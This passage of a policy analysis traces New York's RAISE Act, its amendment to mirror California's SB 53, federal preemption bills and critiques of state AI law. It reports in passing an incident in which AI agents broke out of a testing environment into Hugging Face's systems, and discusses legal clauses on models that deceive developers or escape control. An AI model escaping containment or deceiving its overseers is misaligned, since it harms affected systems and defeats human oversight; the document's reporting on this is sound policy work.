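Finally, he did not expect a federal safety law. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws with nothing to replace them. He wrote that waiting out even one presidency was dangerous, because language models had gone from curiosities to elite programmers in four years. RAISE's sponsors took a similar view. Bores told Transformer that a federal law would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists".

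Ball's October draft met half of Salib's challenge by describing an alternative in detail. It also supports Salib's first point. Because the draft relies on the common law, juries and state judges would decide what reasonable care means for an AI developer only after harm has occurred. This leaves much the same vagueness that Frazier complained of. Salib's argument is weaker against objections to particular clauses. Ball's complaint about SB 53's deception clause would not apply to every law, and California fixed the problem with a few words.

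### What Washington has done since

Congress dropped the ten-year ban in 2025, but Republicans were seeking preemption again by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump issued an executive order in December, the same month Hochul signed RAISE. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to win in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would displace existing and future state laws. Salib had predicted the administration's position well up to that point.

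The patchwork he had doubted was also slow to appear. CSIS found that state frontier bills had converged on the same core of published safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation, and that the most demanding proposals had failed. But Illinois, the third state to enact such a law, requires outside audits, while California and New York do not. This is roughly what Salib expected when he said that a second, third or fourth law might cause trouble. CSIS's finding has little bearing on pricing, discrimination or mental health, where Ball also wanted to block state laws.

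His prediction about Washington began to look less certain in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The administration considered reviewing such models before release, but the order it issued in June made the reviews voluntary. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that day. The draft offered the kind of trade Ball had proposed, with federal transparency duties in exchange for three years of preemption, but added independent auditors under federal supervision.

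In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, which he thought included a Texas ban on building systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He would have accepted a federal regime on catastrophic risk that replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk.

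Bullock's article partly supports each side. Parts of the federal draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, so the states had given Congress a model, as Bores hoped. But Bullock also agreed with Frazier that states lack the capacity to supervise this industry. He pointed out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring a better one.

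In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on frontier AI. Its text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has close similarities to Ball's draft. Its test for a "large frontier developer" uses the same threshold of $1 billion over 36 months and adds a revenue requirement. Its preemption clause also says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in a "Covered Subject Area". But the areas differ from Ball's: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This is close to the exchange Bullock wanted. Like Ball's list, the bill's list leaves out bans on release.

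The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names RAISE, SB 53 and the Illinois law as targets of that clause. So at least two legislators read Ball's phrasing, or something very close to it, as applying to existing laws, which supports the broader reading of his own text.

In other respects the bill goes well beyond what he proposed. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, a requirement he had criticized in SB 53. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and its secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for them. The preemption has no end date, but Ball had asked states to hold back "for only a few years".

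Neither proposal has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Salib was therefore right that New York would have waited a long time for Congress, although a serious federal bill appeared sooner than he expected. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change in control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard.

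## How the bill was amended and whether that answers Ball's objections

In December 2025, Governor Hochul signed the version of the RAISE Act that Ball had reviewed in August, but only after legislators had agreed to replace it. New York will instead enforce the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### From the June vote to the final law

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill, and its opponents lobbied her in the meantime. Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked for a veto. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. From June, the network spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Its Google ads about RAISE appeared more than six million times, and some of its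 Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Bores said that venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits to his drafts and then spent money to kill the bill.

In December, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running an ad attacking Bores, then a candidate for Congress, over the act. One person who had read Hochul's edits to the bill guessed that the super PAC had scared her, but her spokesperson said she judges legislation on its merits.

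Those edits replaced the whole bill with a minimally changed version of SB 53. Lapowsky, a journalist writing for Transformer, learned of them from two anonymous sources, one of whom described the governor's message as "take it or leave it". They said Hochul was offering more than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked for, since the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. One source saw little difference between the rewrite and a veto. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, so repeating it in New York would mainly have let a second attorney general punish the same violations.

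According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. They also won stronger wording for the safety plan and a new state office with broader authority than California's SB 53 provides. They failed to restore the test based on computing costs or the ban on releasing unsafe models. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

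Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. In her memo, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and recorded the legislature's agreement to change it. They used a New York procedure called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill and legislators then pass a second one containing the negotiated changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, as A9449 in the Assembly. Hochul signed the Senate's version, S8828, on 27 March, according to the law firms DWT (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

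### What the amendment changed

The table compares the June bill with the final law, as the New York State Senate printed it in S8828, and with California's SB 53 as enacted.

| | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
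| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | Dropped | Not covered |
| Safety plan | Protections must "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer "handles" risks | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Casualty threshold | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
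| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The revenue test creates the gap that a supporter of RAISE had feared in the case of Safe Superintelligence. A company with no sales that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" but not a large one. It must report incidents but does not have to publish a safety framework. If it hid an incident, the attorney general could not fine it under this law, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

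The new definitions are wider in one respect, because the final law drops the June bill's cost test and counts only computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will become frontier developers, though the heavier duties will still fall only on those with $500 million in revenue.

The June bill covered a company that only distilled other people's models only if it spent more than $100 million doing so. One of Lapowsky's sources therefore overstated the loss in saying that dropping distilled models "let China off the hook". The source's reason was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained its models by distillation. The revenue test probably matters more than this change for Chinese developers, which generally earn less, as City & State points out. Among American companies, dropping distillation mainly exempts the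 cheaper versions that large developers make of their own flagship models.

The final law does not require developers to put a warning about an unsafe model in their safety plan, although City & State reported that it would and Edwards (2026) repeated this in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which would amount to a warning only if the results were bad. The developer could then still release the model unless its own framework ruled that out. The final law requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, where the June bill used only the word "implement", and the attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't comply. Ball's word "pseudoregulatory" therefore fits the final law better than the June bill.

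The lower casualty threshold slightly widens the range of disasters that a developer must plan for. An attack that would kill 60 people now counts, as does one in which a model evades its developer's control. But the amendments also lowered the fines. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frazier's complaint that big labs could treat penalties as a cost of doing business is stronger against this law than against the bill he was criticizing.

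### The new office and the attorney general's unit

Incident reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Large developers must register with DIGIT, renew every two years and share its running costs. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

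DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". DWT contrasts this with California's law, which gives no agency broad rulemaking authority. DIGIT can also consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

The state is still hiring the staff to do this. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce RAISE and other AI safety laws, to be led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. EconoTimes' *New York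 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring.

Frazier had warned that the attorney general's office lacked staff and expertise and might therefore go after the smaller labs. A specialist unit partly addresses the lack of staff and expertise, though nobody can judge its expertise until it has hired people. The risk to smaller labs is largely gone, because the attorney general can seek the law's fines only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

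### A theft that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that could help a novice build a pathogen. The developer discovers the theft on a Monday morning, and nobody has been injured so far.

The June bill would have required the developer to report the theft by Thursday morning. Its list of incidents included theft of model weights, and a theft of this model would be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

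Under the final law, the developer need not report the theft at all. Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which has not happened here. The remaining clause concerns a model that deceives its own developer, which an ordinary theft does not involve. The law also has a 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger to life, but read literally, it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it would not apply even if the thieves sent a message announcing an attack.

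Ball's federal draft would not have filled this gap, because it contains no direct duty to report. The developer would have to tell officials about the theft only if its own published plan promised that, whether or not the theft counted as an incident.

Ball did not ask for a gap like this one either. He objected to trivial reports, and suggested limiting one clause of SB 53 to deception that posed a material risk. The theft of a model that can help build a pathogen is a material risk on any ordinary understanding, so by his own reasoning Hochul should have kept the report she removed when she substituted California's text.

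DIGIT might be able to restore the requirement by rule, because a duty to report stolen weights would help safety. But a developer could argue that an office cannot require by rule what the legislature removed from the statute, and a court would have to decide.

### Whether there will be too many reports

On SB 53's deception clause, the final law gives Ball what he wanted, because it adopted California's revised wording.

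Nobody can yet check Ball's forecast of excessive reports against New York's experience, because reporting does not begin until 1 January 2027. DIGIT's first summary is due a year later and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. California has applied a nearly identical definition since January 2026, so the first evidence should come from there. Excessive reporting looks unlikely in either state, because three of the definition's four clauses require actual harm.

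An incident from July 2026 shows how narrow the definition is. A swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The June bill would probably have required a report, since the agents were acting on their own and the break-in was evidence of what they might do elsewhere. The final law sets two conditions for reporting a break-in that injured nobody, and a company's lawyers could dispute both. The agents must have deceived their developer to get around its controls, and they must have done so in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

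DIGIT must also give the public a way to report incidents, which might bring in more reports. But the office only has to review the reports that developers send.

### Whether the law is getting stricter

Ball predicted that once legislators had a disclosure law, they would keep adding to it. In the nine months after the June vote, New York instead removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90%. Like the cuts before the vote, this is only weak evidence against him. By the autumn of 2026, before the law had taken effect, the governor and one of its sponsors both wanted to strengthen it.

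At her September press conference, Hochul said that the state could look into an AI "kill switch" that would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards called this a significant about-face for a governor who had watered down the bill a year earlier. The idea is close to Ball's example of the passage on shutting down models that California later cut from SB 53, although that passage would have required only disclosure, while a kill switch rule would require companies to act. The same day, Clark (2026) noted a new bill to build on the state's AI safeguards in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*. In November, Hochul promised to make AI regulation a key topic of her next State of the State address, as Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*.

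Gounardes has gone furthest. At the end of October he and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that would:

- let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk
- require examiners whom the state licenses to evaluate companies' safety practices
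- make developers report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated
- allow the attorney general to ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York

The last item would bring back something like the release ban. The bill would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. That test is close to the one in Ball's federal draft, and it would cover a rich company with no product. The bill is still a proposal, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new legislature meets in January.

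All this fits Ball's prediction, but it is harder to show that the original law caused it. The new bill relies on RAISE for its name and for the office that would administer it. But Ben Snyder of Encode, who supports the bill, pointed to other reasons for it. He told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents in which its models did things they weren't supposed to do, and he cited public concern and the lack of federal policy. Members of Congress also proposed a kill switch in the summer of 2026, as Spangler reports, though they had no earlier disclosure law to build on. New York might well have proposed the same measures without RAISE, though it would have had to create an office first.

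DIGIT's rulemaking power supports Ball's objections more directly, because it lets officials add disclosure duties without a vote. The limits of this power are uncertain. The statute mentions sharing plans and protocols, providing information about the aftermath of incidents, and sending frameworks to the office. None of these would require a developer to build or test a model in a particular way, and a rule that did might exceed the office's authority.

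Illinois goes further than New York by requiring an outside audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three states' frontier laws, and a large developer that serves all three states will have to commission the Illinois audit whatever New York decides. Ball's fear that audits become box-checking therefore matters again, even though New York's law doesn't require them. Snyder's case for the RAISE Act 2.0 is partly a reply to that concern. He wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, so that they can judge a company's claims critically. He also complained that outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to information. Expert examiners with enough time would be less likely to treat an audit as box-checking, but someone would have to find and license them.

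### What the amendment did to Ball's other complaints

The final law is still about catastrophes. It does not cover Bores's example of criminals using Hexstrike-AI, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. But Ball's worry that early laws on rare disasters would set the agenda has not come true in New York, where legislators have also addressed the everyday harms he thought more pressing. In May 2025, a month before RAISE passed, the state enacted a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm. In November 2026, Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys that contain AI chatbots.

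The amendment is a mixed answer to Ball's objection about robots. The amended law covers only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model trained solely to run one manufacturer's warehouse machines would probably not be covered, however much computing its training took. But DIGIT's yearly report must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. This gives the state a regular occasion to reconsider its assumptions, which the June bill did not provide.

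The amendment made Ball's question about whom these laws help harder to answer. Bores had argued that a legal minimum protects careful companies from rivals that cut their testing short. The June bill set that minimum through the duty to reduce risk appropriately and the release ban, and the amendment removed both. Under the final law, Company B in Bores's example can publish a plan for three months of testing, carry it out and release its model, and the attorney general will have no grounds to sue. Ball also asked what the pitch to the taxpayer was, and the sponsors have a slightly better answer now because large developers pay for DIGIT.

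### Ball's silence on the amended law

Ball wrote about state legislation again on 15 January 2026, nine days after lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Ball, 2026) mentions neither RAISE nor SB 53. It discusses the new session's bills on subjects such as pricing, child safety and discrimination, and its tone is much angrier than that of his August writing. Ball accused the lawmakers behind these bills of making no effort to educate themselves about generative AI.

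Several of the bills Ball criticized came from New York. One would make developers list the web address of every training data source. Another would require health insurers to submit the algorithms and training data of any AI they use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An insurer using GPT-5.2 would have to submit material that belongs to OpenAI. Legislators present such bills as transparency measures, and Ball concluded that the word "transparency" no longer implies light regulation. His conclusion has some bearing on RAISE, because its supporters also call it a transparency law, but he did not make that connection.

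Ball thought a true patchwork of state rules was possible and perhaps likely, though he acknowledged that it was early in the session. That has not happened so far with frontier AI, where New York adopted most of California's text. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (February 2026) predicted that targeted state laws of this sort would converge. Ball's post describes another possible outcome, in which a few frameworks survive and the strictest generally becomes the national standard, as happened with data privacy. If frontier AI law develops that way, Illinois's audits will matter more to developers than anything Hochul removed from RAISE.

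Ball concluded from all this that federal preemption "really must be expansive", and he wrote that his own proposal would have displaced almost every law discussed in the post. The second claim looks too strong, because he also attacks a Washington bill in the post that would restrict how schools use AI, and his proposal expressly left states free to pass such laws.
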